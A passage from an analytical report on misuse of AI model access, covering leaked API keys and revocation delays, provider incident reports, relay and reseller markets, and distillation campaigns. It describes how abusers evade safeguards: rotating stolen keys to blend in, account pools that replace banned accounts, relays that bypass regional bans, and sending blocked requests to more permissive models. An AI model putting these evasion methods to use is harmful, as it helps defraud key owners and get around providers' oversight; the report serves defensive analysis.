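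They then sent 9,746 emails to the organisations responsible. More than half bounced, but they reached 71% of the sites by trying several addresses for each. Two weeks later, half of the exposed keys had disappeared from the web pages, but the number of active keys had fallen by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After 172 days, 660 of the original 1,175 (56%) still worked.

Removing a key from a page does little once somebody has copied it, and old versions of the page may survive in caches and archives. Many owners don't seem to realise this. OpenAI keys disappeared from web pages faster than any others, falling by 71% within two weeks, but Demir and colleagues found that many sites removed keys for OpenAI and some other services without revoking them. On GitHub, Leon found that more than half of the keys that owners took down still worked. The University of Vienna's *Distinguished Paper Award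 ACM CCS 2025* (2025) summarises a study in which Schmidt, Schrittwieser and Weippl examined 10,331 mobile apps and found that developers often delete a secret from the next version of an app but forget to revoke it.

Part of the delay occurs because key owners don't know about the leak. Of the 53 organisations that acknowledged the emails from Demir and colleagues, 39 had not known about the exposure. Truffle Security also believes that most developers who leave a secret exposed don't know it has leaked. But roughly 14 of the replies to Demir and colleagues came from people who did know, one of whom admitted that the problem "regrettably remained unaddressed".

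In *Mind your key*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 444 iPhone apps with AI features and found that 282 exposed a way to use the model at the developer's expense. They wrote to all 282 developers and retested the apps 90 days later. By then, 78 apps (28%) properly refused access, while 66 (23%) still allowed it. Most of the rest had become unreachable or returned errors. The abstract gives the share that "remained exploitable" as 72%, but that figure counts every app without a clear fix, including 83 that no longer responded.

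Only 54 of the 282 apps exposed a provider key. Developers had revoked 15 of those keys by the second test, 12 for OpenAI and three for Gemini. In the other 228 apps, the weak point was the developer's own server, which passed requests on to the model. Ninety-two of these servers required no credential, and others accepted tokens that had expired or would remain valid for years (a hundred, in one case). An AI provider could stop the abuse by disabling the key behind such a server, but this would also shut down the app for every user, and a lasting fix has to come from the developer.

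Android app developers were not much more responsive. *LM-Scout* (2025), a study of how Android apps connect to language models, reports that many developers did not reply or considered the problem insignificant, though 16 apps had improved their security by the time the paper was written. One developer overlooked the researchers' email for several months and got in touch after losing money in an attack on the app.

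### Sending the key to the company that issued it

The issuer of a key can disable it without waiting for the owner. The GitHub scanning that catches leaked Claude keys is open to other issuers too. Each issuer gives GitHub the format of its keys, and GitHub searches public repositories for matching strings. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program*, GitHub sends each match to a web address the issuer has chosen. The issuer then checks whether the key is real and, according to GitHub's *About secret scanning*, decides whether to revoke it, issue a new one or contact the owner. GitHub also searches public packages on npm, a library of shared JavaScript code, and sends matches to the issuer. If the key is in a private repository with scanning switched on, GitHub alerts the repository's administrators and the person who added the key.

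OpenAI joined GitHub's programme in 2021. GitHub (2021) announced that OpenAI would automatically disable the keys it received and notify their owners, and that the whole process takes "just a few seconds". GitHub (2024) announced the same arrangement with Anthropic three years later. Amazon's standard response in 2024 was milder. As the Permiso case showed, it restricted an exposed key and left the rest to the customer. The programme now has hundreds of issuers, and GitHub counted 39 million leaked secrets in 2024.

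There is some evidence that GitHub's programme leads to more revocations. Truffle Security found that AWS keys leaked on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those leaked on GitLab or Bitbucket, and credits the programme. The comparison holds the type of key constant, but it is not an experiment, and people who use GitHub may differ from people who use the other two sites. An outsider who tests a revoked key also can't tell whether the owner or the issuer revoked it, so issuers may have made some of the cluster of revocations that Leon saw in the first three days and attributed to developers.

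The system doesn't catch keys that leak outside GitHub. The 181 OpenAI keys in the study by Demir and colleagues were on live websites, and most of the keys they found in JavaScript files had been added when a developer's software built the site, so a search of the source code would have missed them. OpenAI keys were also among the working secrets that Truffle Security found on GitLab and Bitbucket, four years after OpenAI began disabling keys found on GitHub.

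GitHub also tries to prevent leaks by blocking uploads that contain a recognisable secret. Truffle Security estimates that this roughly halves the rate at which such secrets reach public code. However, 51.8% of the working secrets the company found had a format that the block does not recognise.

Someone who finds a key outside GitHub may struggle to report it. Demir and colleagues found that the owner's email address often doesn't work, and Truffle Security notes that some issuers have no clear channel for reports. The company wants issuers to accept found keys directly from software and revoke them immediately, as GitHub already does for its own access tokens. In a demonstration, an automatic check found and revoked one of those tokens 12 seconds after it went public, sooner than any stranger had tried Truffle Security's bait keys.

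### Should the owner decide?

Some issuers let their customers decide whether to revoke a leaked key. WorkOS, which sells login features to software companies, notifies a customer's administrators when one of its keys leaks (GitHub, 2024). Zuplo, which manages access to APIs, lets customers choose in advance between an email and automatic revocation (GitHub, 2022).

The argument for this is that only the owner knows what will break. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) attributes the long life of leaked secrets to teams that can't replace them without risking an outage. The results in *Keys on Doormats* partly fit this explanation. The most popular websites revoked their keys less often than moderately popular ones, and Demir and colleagues suggest that large sites may use the same key in more places. The least popular sites also revoked their keys less often, perhaps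 because they lack the staff. A hospital or a payment service could reasonably accept an hour of controlled exposure to avoid a sudden failure.

Some owners also publish a key on purpose. One company told Demir and colleagues that its exposed AWS key could only add data to a single stream, and that the added security would not justify hiding it. Automatic revocation would have broken a working product and prevented only a few junk entries. But when the researchers followed up on such replies, they found that several owners were wrong about what their "safe" keys could do.

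The case for automatic revocation seems stronger for AI keys. A thief can run up a large bill within hours and may also use the model to defraud or attack other people. An owner deciding whether to revoke a key and risk an outage has little reason to consider the harm to others. The tracking studies also make it hard to trust that owners will revoke leaked keys soon, or at all. Zuplo's system partly addresses the objection to automatic revocation by letting customers who fear an outage opt out before a key leaks. An AI provider could offer the same choice and still make revocation the default.

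### Which delay costs the most

When revoking a leaked key is left to its owner, the revocation delay hardly matters, since sixteen minutes is about 0.01% of Verizon's 94 days. Nearly all of the exposure comes from the time before anyone notices the leak and the time between noticing it and acting. The second period may well be longer, given that 74% of the keys in *Keys on Doormats* still worked two weeks after the warnings went out. But some recipients may never have read the email, in which case part of that time passed before they knew of the leak.

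The Permiso test gives an idea of what these delays can cost. The sex-chat service averaged about 26 model calls a minute, at a cost of roughly $73 an hour. At that rate:

| Delay | Model calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds (Google service-account key) | 2 | $0.10 |
| 1 minute (newer Gemini key) | 26 | $1.20 |
| 16 minutes (older Google key, median) | 420 | $19 |
| 2 days (Permiso's test) | 75,000 | $3,500 |
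| 94 days (Verizon's median) | 3.5 million | $165,000 |

The last row is unrealistic for most accounts, because a spending limit or an unexpectedly large bill would usually end the abuse sooner. The short delays keep losses small only for this kind of use, because someone who needs a single dangerous answer could get it well within 16 minutes.

When the issuer revokes automatically, discovery and decision take seconds, and the revocation delay makes up almost all of the remaining exposure. If an issuer orders a key disabled within 10 seconds and the order takes 5 seconds to spread, the key stops working long before the 9 minutes that Entro's fastest intruder needed. No abusive request succeeds, so the time to cut-off is zero. If the order takes 16 minutes to spread, many thieves will arrive while the key still works. Honea (2026) proposes in *This Key Will Self-Destruct* that every leaked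 key should be dead or dying within 60 seconds of its discovery, but a "dying" key of the older Google type could still work for a thief for another 20 minutes.

A provider that still waits for owners to revoke leaked keys would therefore gain most by revoking them automatically. If it already does, it would gain most by getting all its servers to reject revoked keys sooner. Neither step helps much with keys that thieves take from private computers or buy from one another, because no scanner reports those keys and the first sign of theft is usually abuse.

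## Incident reports: how long abusers kept access

The tracking studies measure how long a leaked key stays usable, but not what a thief does with it or how soon a banned person returns. Some of this is covered in incident reports, which AI companies and security firms publish after closing a case, mostly to warn others. The most detailed recent example is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI publishes similar case studies, such as in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), and Google's security staff describe the theft of model access in *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026).

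"Missing" in the table marks whatever the published account leaves out.

| Abuser | Kind of access | Time with access | What they did meanwhile | How it was found | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion group | One stolen API key | About three weeks | Broke into a retail chain, attacked others | Missing | Missing |
| Lone hacktivist | Several stolen keys | One month | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets | Missing | Missing |
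| Operator of a biology research platform | Resellers and accounts under false identities | Missing | Served dozens of researchers | A classifier blocked a request | Back within days |
| One customer of a reseller | The reseller's account | About an hour | Drafted a whole grant application | Missing | Missing |
| Propagandist in the Central African Republic | Own account | Missing | Supplied daily radio content | Outside tip | Missing |
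| Builder of a surveillance platform | Own account | Missing | Reached the pilot stage | Missing | Missing |
| Romance scammers, probably in Cambodia | ChatGPT accounts and one API customer | Missing | Probably defrauded hundreds of people a month | Missing | Missing |
| Supplier of the resale service Jet Night | Stolen keys | Under eight hours | Ran up nearly $1 million in charges | Probably by the victim | Outages at Jet Night |
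| State-sponsored spies, 2025 | Claude accounts | Missing | Targeted about 30 organisations | Anthropic's own monitoring | Missing |

Anthropic's 2026 report doesn't give the time from first abusive request to ban, or from detection to ban, for any case, but its dates sometimes set an upper limit. A classifier blocked a request from the biology platform in May 2026 and Anthropic banned the accounts the same month, so the investigation took at most 31 days. A group of Russian freelancers started building software for attack drones in mid-May, and the report covers bans up to August, so they kept access for at most three and a half months.

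### Weeks on other people's keys

ShinyHunters is a hacking collective that steals companies' data and demands payment to keep it private. Anthropic found that suspected members had also stolen API keys for Claude during their break-ins, and that one of them used a single key for about three weeks. In that time the attacker broke into a French retail chain, probed another company's systems, continued an attack on a nonprofit and worked on an online shop for stolen card details.

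The group's attacks were much faster than that. In one break-in, the attackers were stealing data in bulk within hours of first getting access. In another, they started with one stolen login token and controlled the victim's whole cloud system about three hours later. The three weeks were therefore a series of quick harms, as defined in the section on models. Disabling the key after a day would probably have come too late for the first victim but could have spared later ones.

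That assumes the attackers had only one key, but they stole keys from several companies. After a new theft, they moved their own work onto the victim's key. If they had another key ready, disabling one would have done little to interrupt that work.

The lone hacktivist, a French speaker, used stolen keys throughout a month-long campaign against political parties, media organisations and think tanks in Europe in spring 2026. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party donors and of students, some of them children. The hacktivist also built a dark web site where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

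This person also rotated between keys, so that the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. Anthropic lists this cover as one benefit of a stolen key, along with free computing and resale value. A new account that starts attacking websites has no earlier legitimate activity to disguise the attacks. A software company may already send thousands of technical requests a day with its key, so a few hundred more from a thief are easy to miss.

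Attackers used a stolen API key belonging to METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, for three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. Even an organisation that studies AI risks can miss a theft for weeks. A model developer had given METR the credits for free, so the $600,000 is what they would have cost a paying customer. The free credits may also have removed a common warning sign, an unexpectedly large bill.

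Replacing a stolen key doesn't always end the thief's access. Anthropic describes criminals who offered cheap access to AI models through software that secretly copied the customer's credentials. When a victim reset an account or key, the malware was still on the computer and sent the criminals the new session. In such a case, the criminals regain access almost immediately after each reset until somebody cleans the machine, which the provider cannot do.

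Thieves also get keys by breaking into companies that store them for customers. In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) count at least nine platforms for AI developers that disclosed security incidents in October 2026, and say the attacks have led to large-scale LLMjacking. They later added Nvidia's Brev, where the incident lasted from 4 to 20 October. Such a breach can expose many customers' credentials at once, and each owner then has to learn of it and act.

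### Nearly a million dollars in eight hours

The thieves in Google's most expensive example needed much less time. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, reports that a supplier of stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. The supplier may have held the keys for longer than this burst of calls, so the time to cut-off could be greater.

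The supplier was working for Jet Night, one of several services that collect stolen access to AI models and resell it to criminals. Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription. Google's analysts believe it can only make a profit at that price with stolen keys. Buying those eight hours of use legitimately would have taken the monthly fees of about 16,000 subscribers, which supports their view.

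Jet Night has announced several outages to its customers on Telegram. Google's analysts think the outages probably happened because victims discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys. If so, revocation interrupts even a business that exists to replace lost keys. Nobody has published how long the outages lasted, which would be the most useful number because it measures how long all of Jet Night's customers waited to regain access.

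The case was extreme but not unique. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m, Warns Google*, quotes Google as seeing charges above $100,000 in a single day, and totals of $1 million at some organisations "before access was revoked". Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a smaller firm, a development company in Mexico that usually spent about $180 a month on AI. Somebody obtained its Google key in February 2026 and ran up about $82,000 in roughly two days. By early March, Google had not agreed to reduce the bill.

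These cases give a better estimate of what a slow response costs than the sex-chat service in the Permiso test alone. The hourly rates below are averages, and the last column shows what each would come to over 16 minutes, Leon's median for older Google keys.

| Case | Loss | Duration | Loss per hour | Cost of a 16-minute delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permiso's planted key | $3,500 | 2 days | $73 | $19 |
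| METR | $600,000 | 3 weeks | $1,200 | $320 |
| Mexican developer | $82,000 | 2 days | $1,700 | $460 |
| Jet Night's supplier | Nearly $1 million | Under 8 hours | About $125,000 | About $33,000 |

The supplier spent money about 1,700 times as fast as the sex-chat service, because it made calls about 40 times as often and each call cost about 40 times as much. At that rate, a company that noticed the theft and deleted its key immediately could still lose tens of thousands of dollars while the deletion spread through the provider's servers.

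Some thieves act even faster. Business Standard (2026) describes a case from May 2026, investigated by the security firm CrowdStrike, in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in a first burst of two minutes. No customer can read an alert and disable a credential that quickly. A limit on spending or on the number of requests would have to contain the burst, since it works without anyone recognising the abuse.

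In the same case, the attacker's first attempts to reach the models failed for lack of permission, and the burst began only after the attacker obtained more powerful credentials. An alert on those failed attempts would have given defenders a chance to respond before there was any damage.

### How soon they came back

The best evidence on return time comes from the biology case in Anthropic's report. The operator ran a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer service. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus more transmissible. Anthropic investigated, banned all the accounts it could link to the platform, and worked with partners to take down the relays that carried the traffic.

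The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, development of the platform continued on ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists who used it may never have lost access, since Anthropic says they "continued to reach" its models through partners with zero data retention. When the report came out in September, Anthropic was still banning accounts from the same cluster.

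"Within days" is vague, but it allows a rough estimate using the earlier formula for an abuser's share of time with access. If the operator took three days to return, Anthropic would have to find and ban each new set of accounts within three days to keep the operator out at least half the time. If cut-off took three weeks, as in the extortion case, the operator would have access 87.5% of the time. This estimate is crude because the operator's own time to cut-off is missing and the figures come from two different abusers. Still, it suggests that the slow row of the earlier table, which used invented inputs, was plausible.

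The bans forced the operator to rebuild, and what Anthropic learned in May helped it recognise the same group afterwards. But the classifier appears to have given more protection against the most worrying requests. It blocked every exchange connected with the original grant application before Anthropic had banned anybody. The operator responded by sending such requests to more permissive models.

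Banning a large group also takes time. In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company said it detected suspicious activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days investigating the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few. The last ban may have come before the investigation ended. Anthropic didn't give the time from the first abusive request to detection, so the full time to cut-off is unknown.

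If a company bans the first account immediately, it warns the people using the others and may lose the chance to identify victims, but waiting lets the attackers keep working. Anthropic chose something in between. Nobody outside the company can judge that choice without a log of what the attackers did during those ten days.

Some abusers change accounts so often that banning any one account does little to stop them. In a case OpenAI published in June 2025, a Russian-speaking malware developer used each ChatGPT account for a single conversation and then abandoned it. Banning such an account afterwards does not hinder its owner, and its short time to cut-off does not show that the provider acted quickly. Anthropic banned the lone operator of a fake-news business in Bangladesh, who had similarly rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic expects this person to try again and has built detection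 around the operation's habits, which is more useful than treating each account as a separate offender.

Repeat offenders also move between companies. After OpenAI passed on a tip about people who had returned to its platform, Anthropic found a Kenyan operation that mass-produced political posts. Either company alone would have seen only part of this activity.

The shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026 is the best-known case of a banned user who came back. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account over violent content in June 2025, about eight months earlier, but did not alert the police at the time. OpenAI found a second account after the police named the attacker. The attacker took at most about eight months to return, and a better estimate would need the date the second account was opened. The second account does not establish that ChatGPT contributed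 to the attack. A faster ban would have made little difference, since the ban already came months before the shooting. It is still unknown whether reporting the account to the police would have prevented the shooting.

### Work that was done before the ban

The shortest interval in Anthropic's report is about an hour. More than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller shared one account and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them used Claude to draft a complete funding application to study a family of viruses, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. Anthropic doesn't claim that this researcher, or the others in its biology cases, meant any harm.

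No realistic ban would have been fast enough to stop this. In the section on models, blocking individual requests seemed the better defence against quick tasks, but here the classifier didn't block the work. The application concerned weakening a virus, which is ordinary medical research, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably tell the two apart and that the most capable biology models should go only to users the company has checked in advance. Access would then be decided before the first request, so response speed would no longer matter.

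A former editor at the Moldovan branch of the Russian state outlet Sputnik used Claude to produce news articles, and also spread false claims about Moldova's president ahead of the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers bans from December 2025 onwards, so this ban came at least nine weeks after the vote, too late to affect it, though it may have prevented later propaganda.

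In two cases, the tools that abusers had built still worked after they lost access. A consultant, probably based in Mali, used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on the customer's own computers with local models. Anthropic acknowledges that banning the consultant stopped further design work but did not affect the system already in use. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had also built a simulation toolkit that works offline.

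Both cases fit the assumption in the section on models that text and code carry over from one account to the next. The Malian consultant may not even need another account. Once software works, its owner needs the model only for repairs and improvements, so a ban blocks only those. The Yemeni group apparently did still need help. It test-fired a rocket, the test seems to have failed, and within hours the group returned to ask Claude why. If Anthropic had already banned the accounts, the group would have lost Claude's help in diagnosing the failure.

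### Catching an operation before it launches

AI companies argue that they can sometimes act earlier than anybody else. They may see people planning a propaganda campaign, choosing targets and writing the first drafts, while a social media company usually notices the campaign once the posts are circulating. Anthropic says this often lets it stop an operation "before it gets off the ground". If so, even a slow ban could prevent most of the harm, because the harmful part has not started.

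The clearest example is a commercial surveillance platform aimed at social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic links it to a company called S2T Unlocking Cyberspace. The builder used Claude to sort people by location, demographic group and political leaning, and had prepared more than 255 fake accounts that seemed intended for later use. Anthropic banned the builder in June 2026, at the pilot stage, and found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages of the system against real targets. Anthropic does not say how long the builder had been working by then, but for this kind of harm, the stage the project had reached matters more than the number of days it had been running.

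The argument has limits. Anthropic says that it can't observe an influence operation once it goes live, so it depends on outside research to learn what happened next. A ban at the planning stage also doesn't prove that the plan was abandoned. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later reports suggest that the campaign went ahead without its help.

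Anthropic says that it stopped a French advertising company's network of about 70 fake news sites early, in the sense that the network had not yet built a real audience. By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles. Its sites were posting near-identical stories within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025, and the ban came no earlier than December. If Claude was writing the articles by that September date, the company had at least eleven weeks of access. The low readership may have more to do with the quality of the sites than with how quickly Anthropic responded.

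Outsiders found some operations before the AI provider did. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner, tipped off Anthropic about a propagandist in the Central African Republic. The propagandist used Claude to prepare pro-Russian material for a radio station that broadcast every day. Anthropic confirmed the tip, removed the account and built automatic checks for similar behaviour.

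Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in the report through outside tips, this one and the Kenyan one. It credits its own detection or investigations for the other seven. It rated the reach of eight of the nine on a scale from one to six, and the Central African operation scored highest, with a four. So Anthropic learned from an outsider about the operation that apparently reached the most people. One case proves little about detection in general, but the result makes sense because people who monitor the media are more likely to notice propaganda that has an audience, and their tips tend to arrive after much of the harm is done.

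### Which cases become public

None of these durations can be used as an average. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. In its biology work, it recently searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It describes five biology cases in detail, but readers cannot tell how quickly it dealt with the rest or whether they needed action.

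Incident reports probably make providers look slower than they are because they cover notable cases. For example, a provider might ban 1,000 abusive accounts in a month, 990 of them automatically within an hour and ten after three-week investigations. If it published only the ten because they were more interesting, readers would conclude that bans take three weeks. Abusers who keep access longer also leave more evidence and do more damage, so they are more likely to appear in a report.

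Leaving out undetected abusers creates an error in the opposite direction. Providers' reports include only abusers they found and banned. Others may have had access for months or years, and including them would make the average time to cut-off longer. Nobody knows how many undetected abusers there are, so we can't predict how far the two errors cancel out.

Providers also have an interest in what they publish, because reports of successful bans reassure customers and governments, while a case in which the company ignored a warning for a month would worry them. Anthropic does disclose several embarrassing details, such as the operator who came back within days and the surveillance work that Claude helped with over many sessions. But it chooses which intervals to publish, and it leaves out the one that would best reveal a slow response.

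The cases from security firms have a different bias, toward large losses. Some of Google's cases come from Mandiant, its business that companies hire after a break-in, and a company that lost $200 to a key thief would probably not hire investigators. The $1 million bill is therefore evidence of how bad a theft can get, but not of the usual loss.

The size of the harm is also often uncertain. OpenAI thinks the romance scammers in the table were probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence is what they typed into ChatGPT, and it could not verify their claims. Criminals have a strong incentive to exaggerate when they report results to their bosses.

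Many of the abusers who were caught had been careless. One of the scammers asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic but named their institutions and job titles in conversation. A member of the extortion group exposed one of their own servers. More careful abusers leave fewer such clues, and the published cases contain little information about how long they keep access.

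## Measurements of resale and account pools

Resellers, unlike most abusers in incident reports, have to advertise to find customers, so outsiders can study them without a provider's help. Researchers have compared resellers' prices, scanned the internet for their servers, and bought access to test what they deliver.

### From account seller to customer

*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) divides the trade into four layers, based largely on a Chinese forum where operators discuss their business. At the top, merchants sell bulk-registered accounts and payment cards to go with them. Pool operators combine dozens or hundreds of these accounts, sometimes with stolen keys, and switch to another account when a provider flags one. The relays themselves are shops that sell access to the public and handle billing and customer support. The customers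 are developers, start-ups and some larger companies.

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) reports that many operators run both an account pool and a shop, but almost nobody runs the whole chain. If a provider shuts one operator down, the account merchants and customers remain, and Qian writes that a replacement can be running within hours. That estimate is based on public discussions and informal conversations, and nobody seems to have measured how long replacement takes.

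Most relay customers probably mean no harm. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and people there who want it include professors, students and hobbyists. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined research papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. Of the 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one unofficial service. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that users in China often lose their Claude accounts without warning, and that these bans have fuelled an underground trade in accounts and relay access.

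MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, also warns that harmful customers can hide in this crowd. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes one such customer, a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the apps as fully human but used Claude to play most of the people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The great majority of the studio's Claude accounts belonged to Chinese relay networks.

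### What one ban costs a pool

When a provider bans one account in a pool of 500, the pool loses 0.2% of its capacity. If the other accounts have room to spare, customers notice nothing. To stay the same size, the operator has to replace

accounts per day = size of the pool / average life of an account in days

A pool of 500 accounts needs about 17 replacements a day if each account lasts a month, and 500 a day if each lasts a day. Faster bans therefore raise costs, as in the section on models, but they don't interrupt the service unless the merchants run out of accounts to sell. Merchants can automate much of the work of creating accounts. Okta found over 105,000 probably automated attempts to sign up to one AI video company, from 251 internet addresses, over about three years.

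Bans matter even less when an account came with free sign-up credit, like those in the pool that Okta described, because the account has little value once the pool has spent the credit. AWS was giving new customers $100 in credit in July 2026, which would last five minutes at the rate of the METR theft, about $1,200 an hour. A provider would protect itself better by checking new customers before giving them credit than by trying to ban them within five minutes.

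### How many relays there are

The largest count comes from the security firm Team Cymru and is reported in Markovic (2026), *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*. Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, which is the "over 10,800" in the article's summary. The number "later grew" to more than 80,000, the figure in the headline. Markovic doesn't say how long that took, or how much of the increase came from new relays and how much from further searching, so readers can't conclude that the trade grew sevenfold.

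Both totals count servers. One shop may run several servers, and some servers may be legitimate, because companies use similar software to share their own accounts among staff. Cimpanu (2026) reports in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* that Team Cymru examined 100 of the servers and found them relaying traffic, mostly from China, to Western AI services. If the sample was representative, most of the servers probably do the same.

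The count may also miss many relays. Of the first 10,867 relays counted, 10,809 (more than 99%) ran one of two related programs. Lenhard found a different pair of programs behind almost every relay, and Zhang and colleagues found mostly that pair behind 11 of the 17 services they identified. Most likely, Team Cymru's scan detects relays by their software and misses those that run other programs.

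Over eight days in late August, Team Cymru also recorded more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connecting to a cluster of 304 relays and uploading about 14 terabytes. Seventeen relays sent requests straight to Anthropic's API, uploading 58 times as much data as they received. Team Cymru considers this consistent with large-scale automated querying but could not read the prompts. Coding assistants can produce a similar imbalance, since they often resend files and earlier conversation with every request.

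Individual shops can be small and short-lived. One that Okta investigated had 881 users and another had fewer than 1,000, according to status pages the operators had left open by mistake. Of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues found, four had closed by the time the paper was finished. The paper doesn't establish why they closed. The cause could be bans, poor sales or operators leaving with their customers' money.

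Another much-quoted number, the 35,000 attack sessions in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), counts attacks on decoy servers that the security firm Pillar set up to look like badly protected AI systems. One of the groups testing these servers was connected to silver.inc, a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 AI providers. That group's tests came on average two to eight hours after public scanning activity, so the owner of an exposed server has little time to notice.

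The 35,000 sessions, recorded over 40 days, came from what Cohen and Fogel call "multiple threat actors". By late January 2026, 60% of the traffic belonged to a separate campaign against servers that connect AI models to a company's files and databases. Many of the decoys also imitated models that organisations run themselves, which have no provider key to revoke. The session count shows that criminals search hard for unprotected AI systems, but it can't be used to estimate how many accounts or keys enter the pools. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026), an article by the security firm Sysdig, cites the same campaign as proof that stolen access has become a commercial market, but it adds no count, so the two companies' reports provide only one measurement.

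### The campaigns to copy Claude

Some of the biggest customers want training data for distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. AI companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic does not allow rivals to distill Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also described one relay network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests.

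In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies, including the same three. The totals below are Anthropic's own and are minimums. The last column shows exchanges per account per day, where Anthropic gives enough detail to calculate it.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak | At most about 860 |
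| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period | About 6 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Missing | Missing |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in ten days | About 280 to 1,100 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | About 13 |

Alibaba's rate is from its busiest period, when it sent nearly 3 million requests a day. Zhipu's rate is a range because Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in one part of the operation and over 3 million in all during ten days, but did not say how many went through the 273 accounts. Moonshot's rate covers almost 300,000 customer requests that Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed to Claude.

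A rate of 860 requests a day is one every 100 seconds around the clock. No person could type at that rate all day, but software that writes code could easily send that many. An account that sends six a day looks like an ordinary customer's. A provider that searched for unusually busy accounts might have caught Alibaba's or Zhipu's but would probably have missed Moonshot's, which stand out only when someone links them to each other.

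At these volumes, accounts also add little to the cost of each exchange unless they are banned very quickly. Suppose each of Alibaba's 3,500 accounts cost $10, the invented price used in the section on models. If every account lasted one day, replacing them would cost $35,000 a day, or a little over one cent per exchange. If every account lasted one hour, the cost would rise to $840,000 a day, or 28 cents per exchange. Bans that fast could make copying expensive, but a provider would have to recognise thousands of accounts within an hour, including those that behave like ordinary customers.

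Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the whole first pool, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba "quickly shifted its traffic" to the second. Anthropic doesn't say how quickly, or how long the second pool lasted, but the return time was evidently short because the replacement accounts already existed. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a company that loses its usual supplier may be able to buy from another company's supplier.

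A company that copies a model through distillation keeps the exchanges it has collected even after the provider bans its accounts. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, but only after more than 13 million exchanges. In its own research, Anthropic found that distillation can greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If that is right, several of the companies may have collected enough before they lost any of their account pools.

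SenseTime, one of the seven, could do some of its copying without any accounts because, according to Anthropic, it bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax apparently resold access itself, through a shell company that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that the shell company's purpose was to collect customers' exchanges with those models.

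Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the companies with "high confidence", based on evidence that includes internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some of the February cases, observations by other firms. For Moonshot, some of those technical details matched the public profiles of senior staff. But neither report includes a reply from any of the accused companies, or enough data for an outsider to check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with these companies and used the February report to argue for American export controls. CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued a similar warning in September. It supports the general claim but may be based partly on information from the same firms.

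Qian objects that the accusations misrepresent the relay trade. Anthropic and the White House have described networks of proxy accounts as a tool for copying American models, whereas Qian describes a much larger market that serves anybody who wants better AI. Both descriptions could be true, with ordinary customers paying for the infrastructure and providing cover for the AI companies that use it to copy models.

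### Acting against the whole organisation

Anthropic now tries to trace relay accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all of that organisation's accounts, instead of banning them one by one. This approach did best in the earlier example of a 20-account pool.

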